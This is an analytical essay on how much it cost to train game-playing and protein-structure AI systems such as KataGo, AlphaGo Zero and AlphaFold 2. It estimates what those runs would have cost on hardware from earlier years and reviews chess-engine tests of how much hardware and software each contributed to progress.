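Ownership and score targets helped the most. AlphaZero learns to judge positions only from who won, so if it loses because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show which corner. KataGo also predicts the winning margin and who will own each point at the end of the game, and comparing those predictions with the final board shows which areas it misjudged.

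The layers in these networks mostly combine information from neighbouring points, which makes it hard for a decision in one corner to depend on the situation in another. KataGo adds global pooling layers, which calculate averages and maximums over the whole board and feed them back into the local calculations. This matters in Go because the ko rule, which forbids immediately recapturing a stone, often makes a local fight depend on threats elsewhere.

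Playout cap randomization addresses a conflict over how long to search for each move. A playout is one pass of the search down the tree. Learning which moves are good takes many playouts per move, because a short search will just repeat the network's first guess. But learning who is winning takes many finished games, because each game has only one winner, and longer searches mean fewer games. KataGo therefore searched fully on a random quarter of its turns, with 600 playouts at first and 1,000 later, and played the rest quickly, with 100 playouts at first and 200 later. It trained only on the positions it had searched fully.

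Policy target pruning solves a side effect of exploration. Self-play programs add random noise to their choices so that they sometimes try moves they would otherwise ignore. KataGo goes further and forces a minimum number of playouts on every move the search has tried at all:

$$n_{\text{forced}} = \sqrt{2 \times P \times N}$$

where $P$ is the probability the network gives the move (after the noise) and $N$ is the number of playouts so far. A move with a 2% probability in a search of 600 playouts gets at least about five. Most of these moves turn out to be bad, and AlphaZero's method would train the network to imitate the wasted playouts along with the useful ones. KataGo subtracts the playouts that the search would not have chosen for itself before it trains on the result.

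The six factors multiply to only about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that the short test runs understated the gains, since several techniques were still becoming more useful when the runs ended, and attributes some of the rest to differences in engineering. Part of the gap probably also comes from starting with a small network. KataGo's first network had 6 blocks of 96 channels, and its last had 20 blocks of 256. By Wu's rule of thumb, compute grows with the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, so the first network took 1/24 as much compute to run as the last. KataGo did not switch to the full size until day seven or eight. None of the test runs isolates the effect of starting small.

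According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, major bug fixes and minor optimisations also helped KataGo's second run surpass its earlier one-week run in just over three days, on slightly less hardware.

### Two small-budget programs from 2026

Jang's AutoGo used about 3,000 GPU-hours. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the final run cost about $3,000, paid from $10,000 in donated computing credits. According to Jang's *AutoGo* repository, the best version wins 77% of its games against a recent release of KataGo.

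But AutoGo reached that 77% by training against KataGo. A program that practises against one opponent may learn that opponent's weaknesses, so the result does not show that AutoGo is the stronger player in general. At the time of the interview, Jang was still checking whether the method would work from random play. AutoGo's cost is therefore the cost of catching up with a strong program that anyone can download, and no such program was available in 2015.

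The other example is the chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), a small network trained from random play in 2.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs, or 480 GPU-hours. AlphaZero's chess run took nine hours on 5,000 TPUs, or 45,000 TPU-hours. The second figure is about 94 times the first, but GPU-hours and TPU-hours are different units, so the ratio is not a direct measure of the saving.

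The two programs are not equally strong, so the comparison isn't like for like. Braun's program reached a rating of 3,251 on the project's own scale, where it scored 53% against the chess program Stockfish 13 limited to 200,000 positions a move. The Stockfish that AlphaZero beat searched 60 million positions a second, so it would have searched 200,000 in about a three-hundredth of a second. Stockfish 13 is a later and better version, but not by enough to make up for that difference. The result doesn't carry over neatly to Go either. Braun considered tuning the system on small Go boards but decided that the lessons were unlikely to transfer directly to chess.

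### AlphaFold 2 was cheap from the start

In its 2020 announcement, DeepMind said it had trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on 128 TPU cores, roughly equivalent to 100–200 GPUs. Jumper and colleagues later reported training it for about 11 days on the same number of cores. Eleven days on 100–200 GPUs is about 26,000 to 53,000 GPU-hours.

RoseTTAFold, the first academic program to follow AlphaFold 2, appeared in 2021 but was less accurate, so its cost isn't the price of repeating AlphaFold 2's result. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) did repeat it in *OpenFold*, by rebuilding AlphaFold 2 from its published description and training it from scratch. On nearly 200 recently solved structures, OpenFold's average lDDT was 0.911, against 0.913 for AlphaFold 2. Training took about 50,000 GPU-hours, which *Post 30* prices at $150,000–200,000 on rented machines.

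The repeat cost about as much as the original, which is not very surprising because the team set out to copy the design exactly. In Go, by contrast, a copy soon cost a fiftieth as much as the one before it. At rental prices, AlphaFold 2's training run cost about a fifteenth as much as AlphaGo Zero's short run. If a good university laboratory had known what to train, it could have paid for the AlphaFold 2 run in 2020 with a large grant.

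OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, 3% of the total, and 95% after 2,500. At the same rental prices, the first 90% cost about $5,000 and corresponds to an lDDT of about 0.82. AlphaFold 1, the best method in 2018, two years before AlphaFold 2, had a median of 0.62 on a different set of proteins. So $5,000 of training produced a model much better than AlphaFold 1, but still short of near-experimental accuracy. In the rest of the run, the network learned finer details, such as the rarer local shapes and how to avoid chemically impossible arrangements.

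Later improvements have made training more reliable as well as faster. AlphaFold 2's loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, caps large errors, and in many early batches the cap left almost nothing to learn from. Of five test runs with the original rule, two learned quickly, two learned late and one failed. Ahdritz and colleagues spread the cap more evenly, and all 15 runs with the new rule learned quickly. They also added a lower-precision mode that runs on older GPUs such as the V100. (Retraining on much smaller sets of proteins worked surprisingly well too, which bears on the question of data.)

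### Cheaper chips or better methods

If a result costs $C_0$ at first and $C_1$ after $t$ years, the average yearly fall is

$$r = \left(\frac{C_0}{C_1}\right)^{1/t}$$

AlphaGo Zero's short run, at $3 million, is a reasonable starting point for Go because KataGo also learned from scratch. Carey reports that the price of computing fell tenfold every four years over the long run and tenfold every twelve years more recently. If we assume the true rate since 2017 lies between these, we can split each fall in cost into a part due to cheaper chips and a part due to everything else. We measure the shares on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold fall counts as half of a hundredfold fall.

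| Period | Total fall | Fall per year | Share from cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero to KataGo, 2017–2019 | about 70 times | 12 times | 8–23% |
| KataGo to AutoGo, 2019–2026 | about 14 times | 1.5 times | half to all |
| Whole period | about 1,000 times | 2.2 times | 24–71% |

The early fall in cost happened in one step and came almost entirely from better methods. Costs did not fall between AlphaGo Zero's short run and ELF OpenGo, which used more chip-years. After 2019, costs fell at a rate that better hardware alone might explain. Even that rate overstates the fall, because AutoGo could train against KataGo. Jang's preliminary guess was that several of KataGo's techniques matter less on faster chips and with a strong opponent to learn from.

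The cost of training language models has fallen at a similar average rate. According to figures posted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and by January 2026 an open project could match it for about $73. The cost therefore fell by an average factor of 2.5 a year.

The choice of starting point affects the measured fall in cost as much as it affected the trend lines. The original AlphaGo cost $100,000–160,000 to train, and KataGo was only about three times cheaper, although it was much stronger and used no human games. For proteins, the costs of the original training run and OpenFold's are too close to give a rate of decline.

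### What the first team pays for

These figures cover only successful runs. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that reaching a result first always takes far more computing than catching up. One reason is that the first team tries to get the system working before making it efficient. Another is that later teams can borrow from earlier work, as AutoGo did with its training partner and Leela Zero did with its extra games. OpenFold trained partly on about 270,000 protein structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted, so its cost excludes that of developing a first model good enough to predict them.

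DeepMind's papers left out several settings, including the constant that controls how widely the search explores, so Tian and colleagues had to choose their own. But they knew that good settings existed. A team that doesn't know this has a much harder time deciding when to give up.

The best accounts of how much a first team spends beyond its final training run come from companies that build language models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs made up 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, data generation and unreleased models. If a similar share applied to DeepMind's projects, the full computing bill would be four to ten times the cost of the final run.

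Smaller projects that followed someone else's lead seem to have devoted a larger share of their resources to the final run. Jang spent about $4,000 on exploration and $3,000 on the final run, which was 43% of the total. KataGo's main run took 19 days, an earlier run took a week, and ten test runs took about 20 days in all. If every run used about the same number of GPUs, the main run was around 40% of the total computation. This rough estimate leaves out informal tests, and many of the test runs served to explain the result rather than to find it.

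This fits the idea that followers can skip much of the exploration, but the evidence is limited. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share to final runs, and found that MiniMax did but Z.ai did not. AlphaGo Zero adds little evidence because Carey's figures of $3 million for the final run and $10–30 million for the project, which imply a share of 10% to 30%, are both guesses.

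Exploration can also cost less than a share of 10% suggests. OpenFold reached most of its accuracy in 3% of its training, so a team could train about 33 designs to that point for the cost of one full run. KataGo's two-day tests served a similar purpose. A careful team in the position of DeepMind's protein group might therefore have spent little on failed designs, although it would have had to guess that early results would predict final ones.

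Salaries probably cost more than computing for AlphaFold 2. If the final run was 10% of the project's computing, all of it would have cost about $2 million at rental prices. A team of twenty, at an assumed $300,000 per person per year, would cost $12 million over two years. For proteins, then, more money mostly means more researchers, and cheaper computing would have changed the budget very little.

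The original run, scaled up for exploration, is a fairer basis for estimating what an earlier funder would have needed than KataGo's fiftyfold saving, because Wu found most of that saving by improving a method that already worked. If final runs use 10% to 43% of a project's total compute, AlphaGo's four GPU-years become roughly 10 to 40, and the 50,000 GPU-hours for AlphaFold 2's design become roughly 13 to 57 GPU-years. These figures assume GPUs from 2015 and 2020 respectively, and the same work would have taken far longer on older machines.

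## What the same training would have cost on hardware from 2000 to 2014

AlphaGo took about four GPU-years to train on GPUs from 2015. A funder in 2005 or 2008 would have needed many more of the machines available then, and the cost depends on how quickly computing got cheaper between then and 2015.

### How fast computing got cheaper

The machines below were among the cheapest of their time for the arithmetic they did. Prices are for the whole machine, in 2025 dollars per gigaFLOP/s (a billion operations per second).

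| Date | Machine | Price per gigaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | cluster of PCs | $1,197 |
| August 2003 | cluster of PCs | $147 |
| August 2007 | small cluster of PCs | $75 |
| March 2011 | cluster of gaming hardware | $2.58 |
| August 2012 | PC with four graphics cards | $0.26 |
| January 2015 | PC with one graphics card | $0.11 |
| October 2017 | PC with three graphics cards | $0.07 |

The price fell about 17,000-fold in 17 years, but not at a steady rate. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the fall came in the five years after August 2007, when builders switched from ordinary processors to graphics chips. A graphics chip does the same simple operation on many numbers at once, which suits neural networks as well as video games. The price halved between 2003 and 2007, and after 2012 it took a little under three years to halve.

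Several groups have measured the trend for graphics chips more carefully. Epoch AI collected data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, leaving out older ones partly because they predate the features that let people use GPUs for general computing. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) tracks the cheapest GPUs, both at release prices and at the prices shops charged. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 data centre chips that Nvidia released from 2007 to 2025, with prices for about two thirds of them.

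| Source | Chips | Precision | Years for price-performance to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI | 26 GPUs common in machine learning | 32-bit | 2.1 |
| AI Impacts | cheapest GPUs at release prices, 2007–2020 | 32-bit | 3.8 |
| AI Impacts | cheapest GPUs at shop prices, 2011–2020 | 32-bit | 5.1 |
| AI Impacts | cheapest GPUs at shop prices, 2015–2020 | 16-bit | 3.0 |
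| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 2.0 |

For comparison, Epoch AI puts the doubling time for AI chips sold since 2023 at 1.7 years.

One reason the estimates differ is precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact, which does little harm to neural networks. Nvidia's datacenter chips gained 16-bit hardware in 2016 and tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues count tensor cores as part of the same trend and find that 16-bit price-performance grew 41% a year. Epoch AI treats them separately and finds 30%. At 32 bits the two estimates are 31% and 30%. A buyer in 2008 could not have had any of the 16-bit gains, so the 32-bit rates are the right ones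 here.

The estimate also depends on the choice of prices. At the start of 2011, shops were selling some GPUs for less per operation than any new release, so AI Impacts measured a slower fall in the price of computation from then on with shop prices than with release prices. A 2017 training run would have cost about 13 times as much in 2008 at Epoch AI's rate, and about 3 times as much at the shop-price rate.

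All of these figures use peak speed, which real programs don't reach. *24.77 Pflops on a Gravitational Tree-Code to Simulate the Milky Way Galaxy* (2014) describes a carefully tuned simulation on 18,600 GPUs of the supercomputer Titan. It ran at 34% of the GPUs' 32-bit peak speed overall, and at 46% during its heaviest calculations. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) adds that such figures cover only the purchase price, not electricity, cooling or infrastructure.

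### The cost of a year-long run

The cost of a training run on bought hardware is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{p \times u \times T} + E$$

where $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $p$ is the price-performance in FLOP/s per dollar, $u$ is utilisation (the share of peak speed the program achieves), $T$ is the number of seconds of use, and $E$ is the electricity bill.

Take KataGo in 2008. Its training compute was about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP if its GPUs ran at 30% of peak. At $1.50 per gigaFLOP/s, a dollar bought about $6.7 \times 10^8$ FLOP/s. With 25% utilisation and a year of use ($3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds), the hardware would have cost

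$$\frac{2 \times 10^{21}}{6.7 \times 10^8 \times 0.25 \times 3.15 \times 10^7} \approx \$380{,}000$$

The $1.50 is a rough guess at the price of a working machine. AI Impacts' trend for release prices implies about $0.20 for the cheapest graphics cards, or $50,000 for the whole run, but that excludes the computers needed to run them. The 2011 cluster cost $2.58 with everything included. So $0.4 million is a reasonable figure for KataGo in 2008, though possibly high.

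The table below applies the same method to other years, using $1,197 for 2000, $105 for 2005 (midway between 2003 and 2007 on a logarithmic scale) and $0.26 for 2012. It leaves out the cost of electricity.

| System | Training FLOP | 2000 | 2005 | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | $2 \times 10^{20}$ | $30 million | $2.7 million | $38,000 | $7,000 |
| KataGo | $2 \times 10^{21}$ | $300 million | $27 million | $380,000 | $66,000 |
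| AlphaFold 2 | $3 \times 10^{21}$ | $460 million | $40 million | $570,000 | $100,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ | $3.8 billion | $330 million | $4.8 million | $820,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | $46 billion | $4 billion | $57 million | $10 million |

The AlphaGo figure assumes that each GPU sustained 1.5 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second), and it leaves out the games generated to train the value network. The AlphaFold 2 figure assumes about 40,000 GPU-hours at 20 teraFLOP/s. The 2005 costs are probably too high, because the 2003 price is already based on the cluster's benchmark speed, and the formula then applies 25% utilisation to that speed.

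If AlphaGo's final run used 10% to 43% of its project's computing, the whole project took between $5 \times 10^{20}$ and $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. The top of that range equals KataGo's total, so KataGo's row is relevant to 2008 even though Wu found its methods only in 2019. About $0.4 million of hardware in 2008 could therefore have run all of AlphaGo's training, including experiments.

AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run would have been too expensive for almost anyone before 2012. Even the three-day run would have cost several million dollars in 2008. A team limited to DeepMind's methods would have had to wait a few years longer to train a program without human games than to train one that first copied human experts.

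### The same runs on Titan

Supercomputers provide another check on these prices, because governments bought them throughout this period. Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the world's fastest in November 2012. It had a peak speed of 27 petaFLOP/s (27,000 teraFLOP/s), cost $97 million and drew 8.2 megawatts.

At 25% of that peak, AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run would take

$$\frac{3 \times 10^{23}}{0.25 \times 2.7 \times 10^{16}} \approx 4.4 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds}$$

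or about 514 days. Titan ran for about seven years, so this is a fifth of its working life, or $19.5 million of its price. Electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $6 million, and inflation brings the total to about $36 million in 2026 dollars.

But 27 petaFLOP/s is Titan's 64-bit speed, and training a neural network doesn't need 64 bits. At 32 bits the GPUs' peak was 73.2 petaFLOP/s, which cuts every time and cost by a factor of 2.7:

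| System | Time at 64-bit speed | Time at 32-bit speed | Cost at 32-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 3.4 days | 30 hours | $90,000 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 5.1 days | 46 hours | $130,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | 43 days | 16 days | $1.1 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 514 days | 190 days | $13 million |

These costs are close to those in the 2012 column of the earlier table, although they are based on a laboratory sharing an expensive machine for seven years rather than a buyer discarding a cheap PC after one. By either method, an ordinary research grant could have paid for KataGo's training in 2012.

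The 2012 date for Titan is slightly too early. Researchers could use about half of its GPUs from March 2013, and it passed its acceptance tests that June. Its predecessor, Jaguar, had no GPUs and reached 1.64 petaFLOP/s in late 2008. At 25% utilisation, Jaguar would have needed 56 days for KataGo, 85 days for AlphaFold 2 and 23 years for AlphaGo Zero's long run. A government laboratory could therefore have trained a network like KataGo's or AlphaFold 2's without GPUs from late 2008, by devoting its best machine to the work for two or three months.

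### How far a tenfold error moves the date

Any of these compute totals could be wrong by a large factor. KataGo's GPUs had tensor cores, which do 16-bit arithmetic eight times faster than the chip's ordinary circuits do 32-bit arithmetic. A wrong guess about how well the program used them could therefore change the total severalfold. AI Impacts quotes a developer who knew of nobody getting close to the advertised 120 teraFLOP/s on real tasks.

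If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, a tenfold error moves the date by

$$2.5 \times \log_2 10 \approx 8.3 \text{ years}$$

which is most of the period in question. The actual effect depends on when the error falls, because prices dropped much faster around 2007 than before or after. The next table shows when a year-long run would first have cost $1 million, interpolating between the prices used above.

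| System | With a tenth of the compute | With the estimated compute | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 2002 | 2005 | 2007 |
| KataGo | 2005 | 2007 | 2011 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2006 | 2007 | 2012 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | 2007 | 2011 | after 2017 |

The dates from 2005 to 2007 are too exact because they assume that prices fell steadily between 2005 and 2008. Clusters of ordinary PCs got only slightly cheaper until graphics chips replaced them. A safer reading of all these dates is 2007 or 2008, when researchers could start using graphics chips. The result for the cheaper systems is therefore fairly robust. Even if AlphaFold 2 needed ten times the estimated compute, a $1 million budget would have covered the run in 2012, eight years before the real one.

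The error in the compute estimate matters much more for AlphaGo Zero. If training took ten times the estimated compute, even the short run would have been too expensive until after DeepMind did it.

### What the formula leaves out

**Memory.** A network and its intermediate results have to fit on the chip that trains it. KataGo's largest network has roughly 24 million adjustable numbers, which take up less than 100 megabytes at 32 bits, so a graphics card from 2008 could hold them. AlphaFold 2 is harder to fit because it stores information about every pair of amino acids, so doubling the length of a protein at least quadruples the memory. Each of Titan's GPUs had only 6 gigabytes. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory per dollar grew just 9% a year, much more slowly than speed, so a team would have waited a long time for cheaper memory. In 2012, it would probably have had to train on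 shorter stretches of protein, or recompute intermediate results instead of storing them, which takes extra time.

Memory speed limited older GPUs less than newer ones, because computing speed has grown faster than the rate at which chips can fetch data. As far as memory is concerned, older GPUs may therefore have run closer to their peak computing speed.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues point out in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that very large training runs often need a dedicated engineering team to split the work among chips. Self-play in Go mostly avoids this problem because each machine can play its own games and send in the results, as volunteers' computers did for Leela Zero. AlphaFold 2's training is harder to split because all the chips train one network together and must constantly share their updates. Supercomputers like Titan had fast connections for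 this kind of work, unlike a room full of gaming PCs.

Nvidia released CUDA, its system for general-purpose programming on GPUs, in 2007. Sevilla and colleagues list machine-learning work on GPUs from as early as 2005, image-recognition networks trained on them in 2006, and a network with 100 million parameters in 2009. But these groups had to write much of the code that later teams got from free libraries, so 25% utilisation is optimistic for 2008. At 5%, KataGo's hardware would have cost $1.9 million instead of $380,000. A company could still have afforded that, and paying a few good programmers to speed up the code would have been cheaper than buying five times as many machines.

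With the same allowance for experiments as for AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2's hardware bill in 2008 rises from $570,000 to between $1.3 million and $5.7 million. The delay could be worse than the expense, because the table assumes that each run takes a year, and a team that has to wait a year to test each design will not try many. In 2008, matching the 11 days that AlphaFold 2 actually took would have required 33 times as much hardware, at a cost of about $19 million, though the same machines could have done 33 full runs a year. In 2012, that hardware would have cost about $3.3 million.

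Most funders in 2008 would probably have thought this a lot to spend on a method that nobody had yet shown to work.

Researchers of the time used far less computing than they could have bought. According to Sevilla and colleagues, the trend for notable machine-learning systems had reached only about $2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP by 2010. One graphics card from 2008, running at a quarter of a teraFLOP/s, could do that in 13 minutes. AlphaGo needed about a million times as much computing. From 2010 the compute behind notable systems doubled about every six months. In late 2015 a group of much larger systems began to appear, starting with AlphaGo, because big companies had begun to pay for them.

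### Whether hardware efficiency was the binding constraint

By contrast, MIT FutureTech's May 2026 essay *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that hardware efficiency (in effect, price-performance) was the binding constraint on AI as a whole for 70 years, and that earlier spending could not have made up for it. Many of the basic ideas were old. Claude Shannon predicted English text from statistics in 1948, and Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron, in 1957.

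The essay estimates the cost of training a modern language model, at $10^{26}$ FLOP, on hardware from three periods. ENIAC, the US Army's 1946 computer, cost \$487,000 and did about 500 operations a second. Running constantly for nine years, it would have completed $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ operations, so the training would have cost about $9 \times 10^{21}$ dollars in today's money, or 70 million times the world's yearly output. The same training would have cost \$12 billion on the Titan supercomputer in 2012, and costs about \$105 million on rented chips in 2026.

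The cost fell 719 billion-fold from ENIAC to Titan, not the 719 trillion-fold given in the essay. The essay's Titan figure also uses 64-bit speed, while its 2026 figure uses 16-bit speed. At Titan's 32-bit speed, the training would have cost about $4.4 billion, and the fall since 2012 would be 42-fold instead of 114-fold.

The first error affects the argument because MIT FutureTech uses it to calculate that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment between 1946 and 2012. With the correct figure, it grew only about 1.7 times more. The growth rates used for investment, 1.5-fold a year before 2012 and 4.3-fold after, also match the rates Sevilla and colleagues found for total training compute, which already includes the effect of cheaper hardware. If the investment rates come from that work, spending per system hardly grew before 2012. In that case, cheaper hardware explains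 nearly all the growth in compute, as the essay says, but we can't tell from the record what more spending would have achieved, because hardly anyone tried it.

The conclusion still holds for a frontier language model, since few buyers could have found $4 billion for one training run in 2012. But the answer is different for the smaller systems, because the language model takes about 330 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero's long run, 33,000 times that of AlphaFold 2 and 50,000 times that of KataGo. Training even KataGo would have cost 1,400 times the world's yearly output on ENIAC and hundreds of millions of dollars in 2000, but from about 2008 a university could have paid for it. Inefficient hardware therefore held back Go and structure prediction until the mid-2000s, but it doesn't explain why superhuman Go took until 2016 or AlphaFold 2 until 2020.

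MIT FutureTech replies that ideas and data depend on computing too. With more computing, researchers would have found out earlier which methods were promising, and those methods would have drawn more people and money. The point about data applies less well here, because a Go program can generate its own games and protein structures come from laboratory experiments. Language models, by contrast, learn from text that billions of people put online, which required cheap computers everywhere.

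The essay's point about ideas is harder to dismiss. Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, whom the essay quotes, wrote in 1990 that slow computers kept neural networks small, and researchers who had only seen small networks had little reason to expect much from large ones. But by 2008 a group could have bought a few hundred graphics cards, trained networks far larger than anyone else's, and seen what they did. So for the last several years before AlphaGo, the lack of computing for experiments was partly a lack of money.

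## Tests of modern game programs on old computers

Chess players have tested what old hardware could do by running modern programs on old machines or at the speed of those machines. If a new program beats an old one on equal hardware, the improvement must come from the software.

### Stockfish at 1990s speeds

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the forum author hippke tested Stockfish 8, a strong free chess program from 2016 that uses no neural network. hippke simulated slower processors by limiting how many positions the program could examine, and rated it at each limit through games against older programs and slower copies of Stockfish. hippke then matched the limits to old processors, with an error of up to two years.

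The chess program Stockfish rated about 3,000 when running at the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common desktop processor in 1997. Garry Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue that year, was rated about 2,850. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level at about the speed of a 100 MHz 486 from 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 purpose-built chips to reach that level in 1997.

hippke rechecked this in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using speeds that people had measured for Stockfish on old processors instead of general speed ratings. The new graph has Stockfish reaching Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC, about ten years before the PC programs of the time did. By hippke's account, the old graph had shown a gap of more like 15 years.

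But the 1997 date is probably too late. Some of the recheck's ratings are below, with the time each search would take at two measured speeds.

| Nodes per move | Rating | 75 MHz Pentium (6,200 nodes/s) | Slow 486 (1,000 nodes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 47 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 22 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 11 seconds | 68 seconds |
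| 17,000 | 2439 | 3 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 4,300 | 1903 | under 1 second | 4 seconds |

Stockfish needs to search about 83,000 nodes a move to play at Kasparov's level. A 1997 PC could do that in about a second, but Deep Blue and Kasparov had an average of three minutes a move. With three minutes, Stockfish would rate about 3,200 on the Pentium and 3,000 on the 486, so the original date of 1994 looks safe and may be cautious.

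The speeds in the last two columns come from real machines. In *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, hammerklavier (2017) described getting Stockfish 6 to run on them after more than two years of failed attempts. The 75 MHz Pentium examined 6,200 to 7,400 nodes a second, and a 133 MHz AMD 486-type chip examined 1,400 to 2,000. A 33 MHz 486 examined about 1,000 after running for three minutes. In *My Stockfish Setup!!! 486 dx 75mhz Video!* (2023), the same enthusiast reported about 1,000 nodes a second on a 75 MHz 486 with 12 megabytes of memory.

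Roman Zhukov ran the most convincing match and posted it in the forum thread *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020). He gave an April 2020 version of Stockfish only enough time to examine 187,000 nodes a move, about as many as it would examine in three minutes at 1,000 nodes a second. Its opponent, Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, ran at full speed on a far newer processor and examined about 1,500 times as many nodes. Stockfish won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11. If Fruit's rating was 2,800, as Zhukov assumed, the slowed Stockfish's rating was about 2,950, close to what hippke's table implies.

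A smaller test gave a lower figure. In *What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz?* (2016), the forum member MikeB cut Stockfish's thinking time to 1/2,400 of normal and played 40 fast games against the program Zappa. Stockfish's performance rating was 2,722, plus or minus 90 points. MikeB guessed that its true strength on a 486 was 2,700 to 2,800, which would put it slightly below Kasparov.

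### Old programs on new hardware

The opposite test runs an old program on a modern computer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked for both tests in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and offered prizes of up to $10,000. He wanted to distinguish better software from software that is only better suited to big computers. A new program may beat an old one on a fast machine partly because the old one wasn't designed to use so much speed.

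hippke tried this in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) with Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s. It lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish 14, so the result shows that new hardware could not rescue it but not how far behind it was.

Comparing two closer versions of Stockfish was more useful. Stockfish 3 (2013) needed 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13 (2021) to play equally well. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. The software gain equals five doublings and the hardware gain three, so hardware supplied about 38% of the progress, measured in doublings.

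hippke put the hardware share at 30–50%, which looks too high. Running Stockfish 3 on eight times the hardware gained it 189 Elo points, and hippke divided this by the rating gap between the two versions, either 379 or 631 points depending on the list. But both lists compare the versions on equal hardware, so the whole gap is already due to software. Total progress is the gap plus the 189 points, which makes the hardware share 23–33%.

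Over an earlier period, hardware seems to have mattered more. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering 2014) describes a comparison by Bob Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty. On the same machine, the 2010 version of Crafty rated 360 points above the 1995 version. Between those years, computers became about 1,000 times faster, which is about ten doublings. Hyatt measured a gain of 80 points per doubling, so faster hardware added about 800 points, or about two thirds of the total gain. Hyatt thought the 360 and 800 point estimates were both too large but trusted their ratio.

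*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives an even higher figure. Across 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in strength, and each tenfold increase is associated with 242 more Elo points. For 104 results by Go programs since 1990, it accounts for 49%, with 246 points per tenfold increase. But hardware and software improved over the same years, so a simple fit attributes some of the gains from better software to hardware. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by citing experiments in which more computing power improved results, but those experiments don't show that hardware caused 88% of the variation.

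They also report 87% for protein structure prediction, but from only five systems, including AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2. They found no computing figures for other systems in the roughly 200 papers they looked at. AlphaFold 2 used more computing than earlier systems and also had a new design, and five systems are too few to separate the effects of the two.

In November 2025, John Kominek posted the newest test, which compared five versions of Stockfish, in the forum thread *The future of computer chess*. Doubling the number of nodes searched gained the oldest version, 1.31, at most 100 points, while Stockfish 16 gained up to 319 at very low node counts. Kominek counted ten doublings as about 20 years of hardware progress and concluded that software had contributed much more than hardware speed.

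These shares differ partly because the number of points gained from a doubling varies. In hippke's recheck, halving the nodes lowered Stockfish's rating by 14 points at the top of the range and 335 at the bottom. Hardware therefore matters most when computers are slow, so its share should be larger in a study of the 1990s than in one of the 2010s.

### Objections to the chess tests

Old machines had little memory, but hippke reduced Stockfish's speed and not its memory. In the same thread in October 2025, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington argued that much of what looks like better software was impossible before computers had large memories. The programmer Ronald de Man replied that 512 megabytes would be more than enough for Stockfish, and that his own computer had 2 gigabytes in 2005. Zhukov's match supports de Man, since Stockfish had only 8 megabytes for storing positions it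 had already analysed, while Fruit had 256.

The objection is stronger for 1994. Vincent Lejeune recalled in a 2020 reply to de Man that 486 computers usually had 4 to 8 megabytes of memory in total. Most of hammerklavier's old machines had 48 or more. Stockfish also ran on the 12-megabyte machine, but nobody has measured its rating on that machine.

Another worry is that programmers tune Stockfish's search for fast computers. hippke thought nobody optimises it for fewer than a few million nodes a move. If so, a version tuned for a 486 would play better than these tests suggest. Eelco de Groot pointed out in the 2016 thread that Stockfish's developers test changes in very fast games, with roughly as many nodes a move as an old Pentium manages in 30 seconds, which would mean the program is already well tuned for slow machines. Neither possibility would make the measured ratings too high.

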